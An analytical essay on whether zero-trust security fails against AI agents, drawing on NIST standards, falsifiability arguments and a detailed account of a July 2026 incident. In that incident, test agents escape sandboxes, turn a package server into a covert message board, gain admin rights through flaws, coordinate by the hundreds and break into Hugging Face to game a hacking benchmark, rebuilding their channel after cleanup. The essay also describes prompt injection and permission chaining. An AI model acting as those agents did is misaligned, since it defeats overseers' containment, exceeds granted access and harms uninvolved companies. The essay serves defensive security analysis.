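# What observations would show that perimeterless security fails against capable AI agents

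## What does perimeterless security assume?

Perimeterless security, which practitioners usually call zero trust, gives nobody access merely for being inside a network. The system checks who is making each request for data or a service, from what device and under what circumstances. Each identity has few permissions, so an intruder who takes over one account should gain little access. The reference description of the design is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Published in August 2020, it formalized an idea that industry groups had promoted since at least 2004. It is officially guidance for US civilian agencies and voluntary for everyone else, but it serves as the field's standard.

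In 2020, access requests came mostly from employees with laptops and from programs that did the same thing every time. Organizations now also give access to AI agents, which plan their own steps, use other software and sometimes pass work to other agents. Whether zero trust still works for these agents depends on what its design assumes.

### One request under two designs

Under a network perimeter, a human resources employee who wants to open a staff record passes the decisive check at login, whether at a desk or through a remote connection. The employee then counts as an insider on a network that a firewall separates from the internet, with access to many systems besides the staff database. An attacker who takes over the employee's laptop gets the same access and can move from machine to machine, which security specialists call lateral movement. Rose and colleagues point out that perimeter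 firewalls are less useful against attacks that come from inside.

Under zero trust, the same request comes from a subject, a term that covers the person, the application and the device together. A small program on the laptop forwards the request to the policy engine, which decides whether to allow it. The engine checks the request against the employee's account and attributes, the condition of the laptop, the requirements set by the database's owners, and reports of current threats. In one version the request must meet every criterion, while in another the engine computes a confidence score and compares it with a threshold for that resource.

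The engine logs its decision. If it approves the request, a companion component called the policy administrator issues any credential the session needs. The administrator also configures the enforcement point, in this example a gateway directly in front of the staff database, to allow the connection. The database, which is the resource here, accepts only connections set up this way. The connection ends when the work is done, when time runs out or when the employee fails a renewed check.

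Systems then use logs of traffic and access in later decisions, to varying degrees. A "singular" algorithm judges each request separately, while a "contextual" one also considers the subject's history. If the employee normally opens 20 to 30 records a day and suddenly requests more than 100, a contextual algorithm can raise an alert. Rose and colleagues prefer this kind but note that an organization's equipment may not support it. They warn that a singular algorithm can miss an attack that stays within the subject's role.

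Perimeterless security still assumes some trust behind each enforcement point. Rose and colleagues compare this area to an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed the same checkpoint and moves about freely. An enforcement point cannot apply rules to traffic once it has passed through, so architects should place it as close to the resource as they can to keep the trusted area small.

### The tenets of SP 800-207

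Seven tenets stand behind this procedure. In plain words:

1. Every data source and every computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. The organization secures all communication, whatever network it crosses, and a place on the company network earns no trust.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privileges that the task needs. Getting into one resource does not open another.
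4. A dynamic policy governs access. It draws on the state of the identity, the application and the device, and it may also draw on behavior and on circumstances such as the time of day.
5. The organization monitors the security condition of all its devices and takes it into account when a request arrives.
6. Checks of identity and permission come before access and go on during use. A request for a new resource or an unusual action can trigger a fresh check.
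7. The organization collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

Rose and colleagues call this an ideal that an organization may not fully reach. Under the second tenet, network location alone is not enough to establish trust, but it can still count as evidence, for instance in a rule that refuses connections from abroad.

### Threats that NIST named in 2020

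The standard's chapter on threats already covers several of today's worries about agents, including stolen credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system and carries its permissions. Under zero trust, an attacker must first take over an existing account or device, so accounts with access to valuable data become the main targets. Requiring a second proof of identity lowers the risk, but Rose and colleagues write that an attacker with both the credentials and the company laptop of a human resources employee may still be able to open the employee database. Zero trust limits the attacker to that account's permissions and may help the company notice unusual use.

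The decision components are a second weak point. Every connection in the organization depends on the policy engine and the policy administrator, so anyone who subverts them can open resources that the policy would otherwise close. An enterprise administrator with access to the engine's rules can do similar damage by mistake. Rose and colleagues recommend careful configuration, monitoring, and an auditable log of every change.

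Rose and colleagues came closest to the present subject in discussing "non-person entities", meaning software that acts under its own identity. They had in mind AI and other programs that manage network security, sometimes in place of a human administrator. They considered it unresolved how such programs should prove their identity. They also foresaw that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task that the attacker had no right to perform, or steal the agent's credentials and impersonate it. This would be easier because software often authenticates with a simple key where a person would need a second factor.

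An appendix lists topics for further research, including what a successful compromise looks like in an organization that runs zero trust. It also identifies a need for metrics that compare the design with older strategies. Without such metrics, it is hard to say in advance which incidents would count against the design.

### How an agent differs from a user or a program

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, running code or using other systems. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent takes in instructions, gathers further context from other resources, processes the results, perhaps takes an action and returns a response. The agent may fetch data or use tools many times before it finishes. Each time, it makes a tool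 call, in which the model writes a structured request, such as a database query or an email to send, and ordinary software around the model carries it out. One common interface for this is the Model Context Protocol, which relies on OAuth, an older standard for issuing access tokens.

A zero trust system treats an agent's tool call like any other request and requires a credential for it. The agent gets its authority through delegation, either from a person or from another agent. TechInformed reported, in an article on government guidance about agents, that some systems create sub-agents for parts of a task without continuous human intervention, so an agent can be several delegations away from the person who first granted the authority. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued that guidance in May with five partner agencies from the US and four allied countries. Its announcement lists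 privilege escalation, in which an identity gains more rights than anyone gave it, and gaps in accountability among the new risks.

Most deployments were designed for requesters other than AI agents. In *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, Borchert, Howell and colleagues (2025) worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example systems meant to let a hybrid workforce and its partners reach resources from anywhere and on any device. Workers make requests at human speed and have habits that a contextual algorithm can learn. The 2020 standard also counts applications among its subjects, but a conventional program follows steps that its developer wrote.

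An agent fits neither description. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns against the common practice of treating it as a service account, a login made for software. Such accounts tend to have long-lived credentials and standing permissions that nobody reviews. An agent is riskier because it chooses its actions at runtime from inputs the developer never saw, and because it can delegate to other agents.

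NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, adds speed, scale and a tendency to try several routes to a goal to the list. Fisher and Galluzzo write that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may raise its own privileges by exploiting a vulnerability or finding an orphaned credential. They also observe that people often share their own logins with agents. An agent can then impersonate its user, and nobody can say with confidence which of the two acted.

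Engineering can address part of this problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity and a delegation that names the person, the task, the permitted tools and destinations, a budget and an expiry time. Under this proposal, an agent can't pass on more authority than it holds. *Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source platform that already does some of this. Every agent receives a cryptographic certificate when it starts, each service behind the gateway can identify the agent calling it, and passwords and keys stay outside the agent's container.

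These measures establish who the agent is and what its mandate covers, but not whether its present request serves the task. An agent may read a web page or document in which an attacker has planted instructions and then follow them, an attack known as prompt injection. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which deals with agents on high-performance computers, argues that existing zero trust systems concentrate on who is asking and in what context, and that a correctly authenticated agent can still depart from its task after prompt injection. *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the models behind many agents, makes the broader point that traditional access controls will not stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds.

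### Three assumptions

Much of the confidence in zero trust, as organizations practice it, comes down to three assumptions. NIST makes two of them.

The first assumption is that a compromise has a bounded blast radius, which is the set of resources an intruder can reach from one compromised identity. Rose and colleagues say fairly plainly that zero trust should keep a compromised account from reaching resources outside its normal purview and from moving laterally, provided the organization has developed and implemented the architecture properly. A defender of the design can therefore blame any wide breach on the deployment. The limit also applies only to resources outside the account's permissions. That may be tolerable for one human resources employee, but an agent with simultaneous access to mail, source code and customer records has a large blast radius from the start, and any credentials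 it picks up enlarge it.

The second assumption is that the system can verify a request. NIST also makes this assumption, in a weaker form. Rose and colleagues write that the system must ensure "the subject is authentic and the request is valid", but they speak of levels of confidence and add that uncertainty never disappears entirely. The engine checks identity, the condition of the device, and whether the request fits policy and perhaps past behavior. For a person, these checks give decent evidence of purpose, because someone on the right laptop at the usual hour is probably doing their job. They are weaker evidence for an agent, which can still pass all of them when it has just obeyed a planted instruction.

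The obvious fix is to have a person approve each step. Fisher and Galluzzo doubt that this scales, because people who face too many prompts click "allow" out of habit. Booth and colleagues ask the public the more basic question of how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

The third assumption, that permissions fixed in advance are enough, comes from common practice rather than from NIST's standard. The standard does apply least privilege, the rule that an identity gets only the permissions its task needs. But it grants access per session under dynamic policy, and a new request or unusual behavior can trigger a new access decision. In common practice, least privilege is static, meaning that an administrator sets the permissions once, before the task runs. Fisher and Galluzzo report that even as zero trust spreads, broad, role-based permissions remain a problem and organizations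 do not always grant access only when it is needed. An agent's abuse of a standing permission is therefore evidence against the practice but only weak evidence about the standard.

The standard does, however, assume that an organization can identify who needs access to what. Even with a dynamic policy, somebody still has to work out what a task needs, and Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) surveys several systems that researchers have begun to build in answer to this question. One of them, Conseca, generates a policy for the task at hand. Another, CapScope, derives the maximum authority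 for the whole task from trusted input and then checks each tool call against the capabilities of the agent that issued it. If such limits prove impossible to write for agents that do useful work, the standard's assumption would fail for those agents.

Agents can weaken these assumptions in ways that a single stolen password does not. Persistence is access or influence that survives the end of a session, a restart or the revocation of a credential. It weakens the assumption of a bounded blast radius, because closing the session no longer ends the compromise. For example, a false entry in an agent's long-term memory could still steer it the following week. Permission chaining means combining individually allowed actions to reach a result that the policy should have prevented. It weakens the assumption of fixed permissions, because an administrator may have good reasons to let an agent read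 customer files and to let it send mail, without having considered that the agent could do the first and then the second. Collusion means that agents cooperate without the system owner's authorization. It weakens the verification of requests, because even a contextual engine, as Rose and colleagues describe it, compares a request with the history of the same subject, application or device, and two agents working together can each have an unremarkable history.

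## What would count as a failure of the design and not of a deployment?

After almost any breach, a proponent of zero trust can cite NIST's proviso and say the organization had not applied the design properly. Forrester's *Zero Trust Doesn’t Mean Zero Breaches* includes the same proviso, stating that the design limits damage "when architected and applied correctly".

The reply that the deployment was incomplete is often true. Organizations usually have to retrofit zero trust to networks not designed for it, and SecurityWeek describes the result as good in parts. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author spent years on such projects in US federal agencies, puts most organizations between the first and second of the four stages in CISA's maturity model. Few breaches, then, happen in a complete deployment, so the reply fits nearly all of them and does little to distinguish a sound design from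 a broken one.

### The same argument about payment cards

The card industry had this dispute in 2009, after intruders stole card data from Heartland and another payment processor. Companies that handle card data must follow a standard called PCI DSS. Visa maintained that no breached company had ever been found compliant at the time of its breach. Yet Heartland had held a certificate of compliance, and SC Magazine reported that the certificate then came under review. Computerworld reported that Visa removed both processors from its list of compliant providers. Visa's *Breach Findings for Large Merchants* (2015) included PCI DSS validation completed before the incident in its profile of large US merchant breaches.

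Visa made a fairer version of the argument in American Banker's *PCI Standard Still the Best Answer to Fraud*, writing that forensic investigators had found significant deficiencies in every case and that specific elements of the standard would have addressed the weaknesses attacked. Anyone with the forensic report can check that. The evidence is still incomplete, because investigators search breached companies harder than others and might find similar gaps in companies that nobody attacked.

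SC Magazine reported, however, that many experts suspected the card numbers were stolen while crossing private lines unencrypted, a route the standard did not address. If they were right, a fully compliant company could have lost its data the same way Heartland did.

*Known Threats Aren't What Breaks You* (Koning, 2026) makes the equivalent case for zero trust. Koning is chief technology officer of ON2IT, which sells zero trust services. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen but valid tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot, to copy customer data from more than 700 organizations. The victims included Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which sell zero trust products themselves. Koning argues that zero trust would have stopped the theft because Drift always connected from known Amazon addresses and the attacker connected from another provider, so a rule about location would have blocked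 every one of the attacker's sessions.

This is better than just saying "not properly applied", because it names a rule and predicts a result. But it covers less than Koning suggests. Koning says the attacker had also been inside Drift's Amazon environment, and requests from there might have satisfied the location rule. Other limits, on which records Drift could read and how many at a time, would then have been needed to contain the theft. Koning therefore has a testable claim about one rule and one attack, and a much weaker claim about zero trust in general.

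### Which claims an observation can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains why this kind of argument is so hard to settle. People can watch a system fail, but they can never observe that it will not fail in the future. Let Y be the set of systems that will avoid bad outcomes and X the set of systems that use some protective measure. Two claims about the measure then behave very differently:

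- The measure is sufficient: every system in X is also in Y. One successful attack on a system that uses the measure refutes this.
- The measure is necessary: every system in Y is also in X. To refute this, someone would have to find a system that lacks the measure and is known to be secure, which nobody can observe.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That does not refute the claim that such passwords are insecure, because someone may still guess his tomorrow.

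Testing whether a measure "improves security" is not much easier. If organizations with and without it suffer equally, a supporter can compare it to lifeboats, which make no difference until the ship sinks. Or the attack may be so rare that a fair comparison would need millions of users. Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and outcomes are the same with and without the measure, the claim has failed.

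The claim that zero trust keeps a compromised agent within its planned blast radius (the reach that the organization intended the agent to have) is a claim of sufficiency, so one good counterexample would refute it. But a defender of the claim can dismiss every counterexample by saying that zero trust was "not properly applied" in the breached system. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, use the example of the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge, which nobody can refute while the meaning of "true" stays open. If "properly applied" just means that no breach occurred, the claim about zero trust is true by definition and gives a buyer no information about any network.

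The defense is legitimate when the meaning of zero trust was fixed before the breach. John Kindervag, who coined the term, says in Help Net Security's *Zero Trust creator talks about implementation, misconceptions, strategy* that zero trust requires more than strong login checks. He points out that the systems from which Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning leaked documents had those checks, but nobody examined the traffic after login. Kindervag can fairly exclude these cases because the concept already included inspecting all traffic in 2010, as Koning recounts. A vendor who adds a requirement only after an agent causes harm can't use the same argument.

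Critics of zero trust can cheat in the same way. Herley's example of an elastic condition is "a sufficiently motivated attacker", and "a sufficiently capable agent" is just as elastic. If a red team (testers who attack a system with its owner's permission) sends an agent against a network and the agent fails, critics can always say that a better agent would have succeeded. A fair test has to specify the model, its tools, its budget and its time limit.

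Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, object to relying so heavily on falsification. They note that Karl Popper, the philosopher behind the criterion, gave no advice on how to design reliable observations. They recommend judging explanations in several ways, including by interventions and statistics. Herley and van Oorschot partly agree. They concede that people can disagree about what counts as a falsification, and that Popper first denied and later accepted that natural selection was testable.

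The objection has some force here. A breach report rarely proves that a given control worked, since logs have gaps and its writers may have missed a fault. That is a good reason to weigh evidence by degrees, but it does not support a claim that no evidence could count against.

*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) holds that every security claim has a lifetime, because it refers to a particular system and model of the attacker. On this view, zero trust could have been adequate for the employees and programs of 2020 and still be inadequate for agents now, even if nobody made a mistake in 2020.

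### Absent, faulty or insufficient

Investigators can classify a breach by asking whether each control that should have prevented the harm was absent, faulty or insufficient. An insufficient control is one that worked as specified but did not prevent the harm.

Financial auditors already use a similar distinction. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, separates deficiencies in design from deficiencies in operation. A company has a design deficiency if a necessary control is missing, or if a control would miss its objective even when it operates as designed. It has an operation deficiency if a well-designed control does not operate as designed, or if the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence.

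The PCAOB counts a missing control as a design deficiency because its auditors judge the design of one company. For a general architecture like zero trust, it matters whether the company or the architecture left the control out. If the NIST standard calls for the control and the company never installed it, the breach counts against the company. If no published version of zero trust called for it, the company followed the design and its controls were still insufficient, so the breach counts against the design.

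In Resilient Cyber's example, an agent may both read customer files and send mail. A planted instruction or an odd chain of reasoning leads it to mail out the records, although the access controls were "technically correct". The kind of failure depends on the details. If the agent needed both permissions because its job was to answer customers by email, the controls were insufficient. If the permission to send mail was left over from an earlier project, nobody had applied least privilege, and the breach counts against the deployment. If a rule against mailing customer records existed but a software bug let the messages through, the control was faulty.

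An insufficient control, one that was in place and working but still allowed the harm, is the strongest evidence against the design, because a more diligent company would have had the same control and suffered the same harm. A missing control leaves the design untested, and a faulty one is evidence of how hard the design is to carry out, but not of whether it would have worked.

The test goes wrong most easily when the specification is vague. If it says only "the least privileges needed for the task", then after any misuse someone can argue that the agent didn't need the permission it misused, and so classify every insufficient control as a faulty one. To prevent this, the organization has to write down what the task requires before the agent runs, and investigators have to stick to that list.

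Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern* sorts four incidents much as this test does: one crossed a real boundary, two went through a misconfigured one, and the last had no boundary to cross. But if an agent crosses a real boundary by exploiting a software bug in it, that shows the control was faulty, not that a working control would be insufficient. Formal proofs that the software meets its specification could rule out some bugs. Herley and van Oorschot caution that a proof covers only a mathematical model, so investigators would still need to check that the running system matched it.

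Finally, finding one insufficient control does not require abandoning the architecture. The PCAOB acknowledges that people can get around financial controls through collusion, and it expects those controls to provide "reasonable assurance", not certainty. One well-documented case would show that an assumption of zero trust does not always hold. Whether the design has failed in practice depends on how often agents can produce such cases and what resources they need to do so.

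### When repeated faults also count

Faulty controls normally count against the deployment, but they count against the design if it works only when its users repair faults faster than any of them can. Anthropic's guidance on zero trust, as quoted by Resilient Cyber, warns that AI is shortening the time it takes to turn a newly discovered vulnerability into a working exploit "from months to hours", at a cost measured in dollars.

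In a simple model, layers of imperfect controls give good protection against a slow attacker but very little against a fast one. Suppose a control has one fault, which an attacking agent needs *a* days on average to find and use, and which the organization needs *r* days on average to repair. If both times are random with constant rates, the agent uses the fault before it is repaired with probability *r* / (*a* + *r*). The following figures are illustrative and assume an average repair time of 30 days. An agent that needs 90 days on average succeeds 25% of the time against one control, but less than 2% of the time against three independent controls, each with its own fault. An agent that needs one day succeeds about 97% of the time against one control and about 91% of the time against all three.

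Real faults are not independent, and defenders can use agents too, which might bring *r* down as quickly as *a* falls. The design should therefore be judged by the best deployment that a well-funded organization could realistically maintain. If agents regularly find faults in such deployments before anyone can repair them, that counts against the design, even though each case involves a broken control. An attack through a known flaw that a company left open for six months does not count against the design.

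Any architecture runs on software with bugs, so even repeated faults would be a reason to replace zero trust only if some other design did better with the same bugs, for example by giving agents access to less.

### Observations that would decide the matter

The table applies the test to the three assumptions from the previous section. An observation in it refutes an assumption only if the organization wrote down its specification beforehand.

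| Assumption | Would refute it | Shows only poor deployment | Would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compromise has a bounded blast radius | An agent affects resources outside the planned blast radius, or keeps its influence after revocation, although isolation, credential storage and revocation all worked as specified | An agent finds a long-lived administrator key in a file it was allowed to read | Capable agents with a stated budget repeatedly fail to get beyond the planned blast radius, and their access ends when the organization revokes it |
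| The system can verify a request | The policy engine makes every specified check on identity, device, context and history, and still approves harmful requests that an attacker induced | Several agents share one login, or the system accepts a token from an unexpected place because nobody wrote a rule about location | The engine stops most hijacked requests and still approves ordinary work |
| Permissions fixed in advance are enough | An agent reaches a forbidden result using only permissions that its task required | The agent misuses a permission that its task never needed | Administrators set limits before the task, agents finish useful work within them, and red teams cannot produce the forbidden results |

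Observations support the design only if the agents were doing useful work. A policy engine that refuses every request stops all the hijacked ones, and an agent with no permissions can do no damage, but neither would be evidence that zero trust works for agents people want to run.

An observation that refutes the last assumption would discredit the common practice of fixing permissions in advance. It would also count against NIST's standard only if the harm occurred even when the system set new limits for each task and checked each request against them.

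### How far one incident should move an opinion

We can quantify the sorting test with Bayes' rule. Let D be the hypothesis that the design is at fault, meaning that at least one of the three assumptions fails for capable agents even in a sound deployment. Suppose a security chief gives D a probability of 20%. A company then runs agents under zero trust for a year, and independent investigators report what happened. All figures here are illustrative.

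In one scenario the investigators find that an agent caused harm while every control worked as specified. The chief thinks there is a 0.6 chance of such a finding during the year if the design is at fault, and a 0.05 chance if it is sound. The new probability of D is

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 75%.

In another scenario they find a breach through a credential that several agents shared. Companies share credentials whether or not the design is sound, so the chief puts the chances at 0.5 and 0.4. The result is

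(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.10 / 0.42 ≈ 24%.

The chief's opinion depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 12 in the first scenario and 1.25 in the second. About eleven independent reports of shared credentials would move that opinion as far as one report of harm with every control working. A long list of breaches may therefore contain little evidence about the design. The list is also selective, since companies choose much of what they disclose.

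The first result is sensitive to mistakes in the investigation. Investigators who often overlook broken controls will sometimes report that everything worked when it didn't. If this raises the 0.05 to 0.3, the same finding lifts the probability of D to only 33%. Good logs and access for outsiders therefore matter as much as the incident itself.

Evidence can also favor zero trust. Suppose a strong red team with capable agents fails to get beyond the planned blast radius. If the chief thinks this would happen 30% of the time with a faulty design and 80% of the time with a sound one, the probability of D falls from 20% to about 9%. Someone who would not lower that probability at all after such a test is making the critic's version of the "no true Scotsman" argument.

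### Is zero trust the wrong model for agents?

Practitioners disagree about which of these findings to expect. Diptamay Sanyal, a principal engineer at the security company CrowdStrike, thinks the problem is architectural. In an interview with Barry in *Zero Trust for AI Agents Is Not the Problem*, Sanyal describes an agent as a persistent entity that holds credentials, makes decisions and starts other agents at machine speed, with "no natural pause point". In Sanyal's account, zero trust is based on the assumption that it verifies every human every time. Sanyal also says that when agents rely on each other's output, a malicious instruction planted in one agent can spread along a path that looks legitimate at every layer of monitoring.

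The premise about humans does not fit the NIST standard, which also covers applications and devices. The point about legitimate-looking paths is more serious. If it is right, even good deployments will suffer harm that no check flags, adding more of the same controls will help little, and the share of incidents with insufficient controls will grow as agents become more capable. Barry goes further than Sanyal and argues that the likelier danger is an agent carrying out a badly worded instruction from a legitimate user. In such a case "nothing was breached", and Barry thinks zero trust offers no defense against it.

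The opposing view is that the old fundamentals still hold and organizations have not applied them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes this view of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during a test. It calls the techniques mundane and only the autonomy new, and concludes that "The AI angle doesn't change the fix," which it lists as least privilege, short-lived credentials, and monitoring of machine identities. Trent (2026) similarly writes in *Practical Zero-Trust Controls for Production AI Agents* that the model is almost never what fails, and blames identity, permissions, and the lack of a readable audit trail.

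If this position is right, harm should cluster in organizations that lack the basics, and auditors should find missing controls more often in breached organizations than in comparable ones that escaped. Above all, if a red team repeats an attack with the same agent after the organization has repaired its controls, the attack should fail. The SANS reading does not yet establish any of this. Finding neglected fundamentals in a breached network does not show that fixing them would have been enough to stop the attack, and only repeating the attack after the repairs would show that.

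Many practitioners take a position in between. Resilient Cyber considers the principles valid but thinks they demand far more of an organization when the requester can improvise. It endorses "least agency", which limits how much an agent may decide as well as what it may access. Maez De Guzman of the consulting firm EY told Barry that zero trust must move to continuous checks of intent and permissions tied to each task. John Sahlin of the government contractor GDIT, interviewed in *AI Agents Are the New Digital Insiders. Why Zero Trust Must Evolve* (Lasky, 2026), also wants organizations to rethink how they manage privileges. This middle position is sensible but the hardest to test, because if zero trust can absorb any control that agents turn out to require, no failure will count against it. Supporters of this position would need to specify which additions still count as zero trust and which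 would amount to a different design.

Nearly everyone in this debate has something to sell. CrowdStrike sells security software, so it benefits when customers doubt their existing defenses. Cisco launched zero trust products for agents at the RSA security conference in 2026, so it benefits when customers trust that approach. Help Net Security's *Zero trust AI agents demand a different kind of security* (2026) presents the views of an employee of Teleport, an identity company that sponsored the article. The SANS Internet Storm Center warns that disclosures like OpenAI's also market a model's capabilities, but SANS itself sells training, and its *SEC536* page advertises a course on attacking AI systems alongside a webcast about the intrusion. Dekker (2025) argues in *Uncertainty in security* that the security industry as a whole earns its money from weak software and from uncertainty about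 how weak it is, and that controls are easy to add and hard to remove because nobody can refute the claim that removing one makes a system less secure.

None of these interests makes a claim false, but they are a reason to give more weight to statements that work against the speaker. Anthropic describes the kind of model it sells as "inherently somewhat insecure", according to Resilient Cyber. That is a fairly damaging admission, although it also suggests that customers should take responsibility for containing what they buy.

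## What did the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face show?

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. They did this without being told to, because they had concluded that Hugging Face held information that would help them pass a hacking test. Missing or broken controls allowed most of the damage, which is evidence against the two companies' deployments more than against zero trust. The main exception is the message board the agents used to coordinate, because they could use it with the permissions they needed for ordinary work.

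The case is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a technical report that covers events from spring to containment on July 20. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises to examine the agents' messages and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, gives a technical timeline. OpenAI contributed to that timeline (Fortune, 2026), so the two companies' accounts are not fully independent.

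### From a note in May to an outage in July

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, which are containers that have restricted internet access and are not supposed to be able to reach each other. Agents need software packages, so many sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog that OpenAI ran internally. Agents that were supposed to be isolated were therefore connected to a server that could fetch material from outside.

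On May 8, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package server, failed, and left a file on the server in the process. Four days later another agent, which was missing a different file, used the server to contact other agents. It left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On May 13 more agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. The agents could do this without exploiting any flaw, because the shared credential OpenAI had given them for fetching packages also let them write files.

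By May 26, agents were reaching the internet through a flaw in the server, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team noticed the board and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI reports no countermeasure until July.

ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. On June 26, agents taking this test found a previously unknown flaw that let them use the shared credential to gain administrator rights on the package server. They created their own administrator accounts and later ran their own code on the server.

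A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, June 27, about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Detection worked within a day and its findings were largely correct, but nobody contained the activity.

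The agents' traffic then grew until the server went down late on July 4. On July 5 responders found an unauthorized user and other signs that someone had taken over the server with administrator rights. This time they took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and started a fresh copy of the server on July 6. They also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. But they treated the event as a break-in at one server. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or see why communication between agents mattered, although responders had described it eight days earlier. Cyber tests resumed on July 7.

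### The board comes back

The new server held none of the old messages. About 47 hours after it came online, agents had reached the internet again. Later on July 8, they were again leaving each other messages, using a different feature of the server.

Wijk and colleagues trace the main board to one agent that had spent hours on a task it judged impossible. The agent noticed other agents' activity on the server and posted a request for ideas, unaware that some agents had set up another board about five hours earlier. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. At least two groups arrived at the idea separately within a day, so the agents did not need any surviving text from the old board to rebuild it.

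OpenAI has a partial explanation. It thinks training reinforced the habit of unauthorized communication, though the evidence is still correlational. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the agents during the weeks when the earlier board and the route to the internet were available. A later review of one of the model's training runs found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply as training went on. If OpenAI is right, wiping the server removed the messages, but the model still tended to look for such a channel, and revoking credentials could not change that.

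### Five days of intrusion

Many of the agents had been given tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but OpenAI found that they accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for shortcuts. OpenAI describes the agents as searching for the solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

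On July 9 agents took over a container that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet, which gave them a convenient base outside OpenAI. On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board for the others. Early on July 11 the same agent found a flaw that made a Hugging Face server disclose some of its data, including credentials for the company's production systems. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects and joined in.

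That afternoon, at 16:07 UTC, an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face production worker, one of the machines that process users' datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 workers in total and took less than 13 hours to get from the first to administrative access across several clusters. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging platform.

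Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and were still active, over 90% joined. Agents took on specialized roles, and a few coordinators assigned work to the rest. Many recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help their peers.

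Hugging Face's first disclosure described a single "autonomous agent framework" spread over many short-lived sandboxes. The company later recovered a log of 17,613 actions, the total shown in its interactive replay of the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) breaks the total down by day, with 7,677 actions on July 11. The count starts on July 9, when the agents were still in the container at Modal, so it includes actions outside Hugging Face. The company says the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its own infrastructure, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*.

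The attack was already much weaker when Hugging Face successfully locked it out. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents ended at once, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why but suspect that some external process shut them down. On July 13, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents and asked Modal to close off the container.

### Old keys and a belated discovery

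Also on July 13, agents regained administrator rights on OpenAI's rebuilt package server through another flaw. They took its signing key, which lets the holder make administrator credentials that the server accepts as genuine. OpenAI did not notice. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

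On July 19, agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, found key material and code that the earlier agents had left in a part of the server readable without a login. They used these to make themselves administrators. From there, agents got into OpenAI's cloud environment and read 956 stored secrets. An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later.

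Responders then worked through the night. They removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for the board. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted the company so that it could replace them. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack because Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own intrusion, according to a timeline that Willison, a software developer, compiled from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

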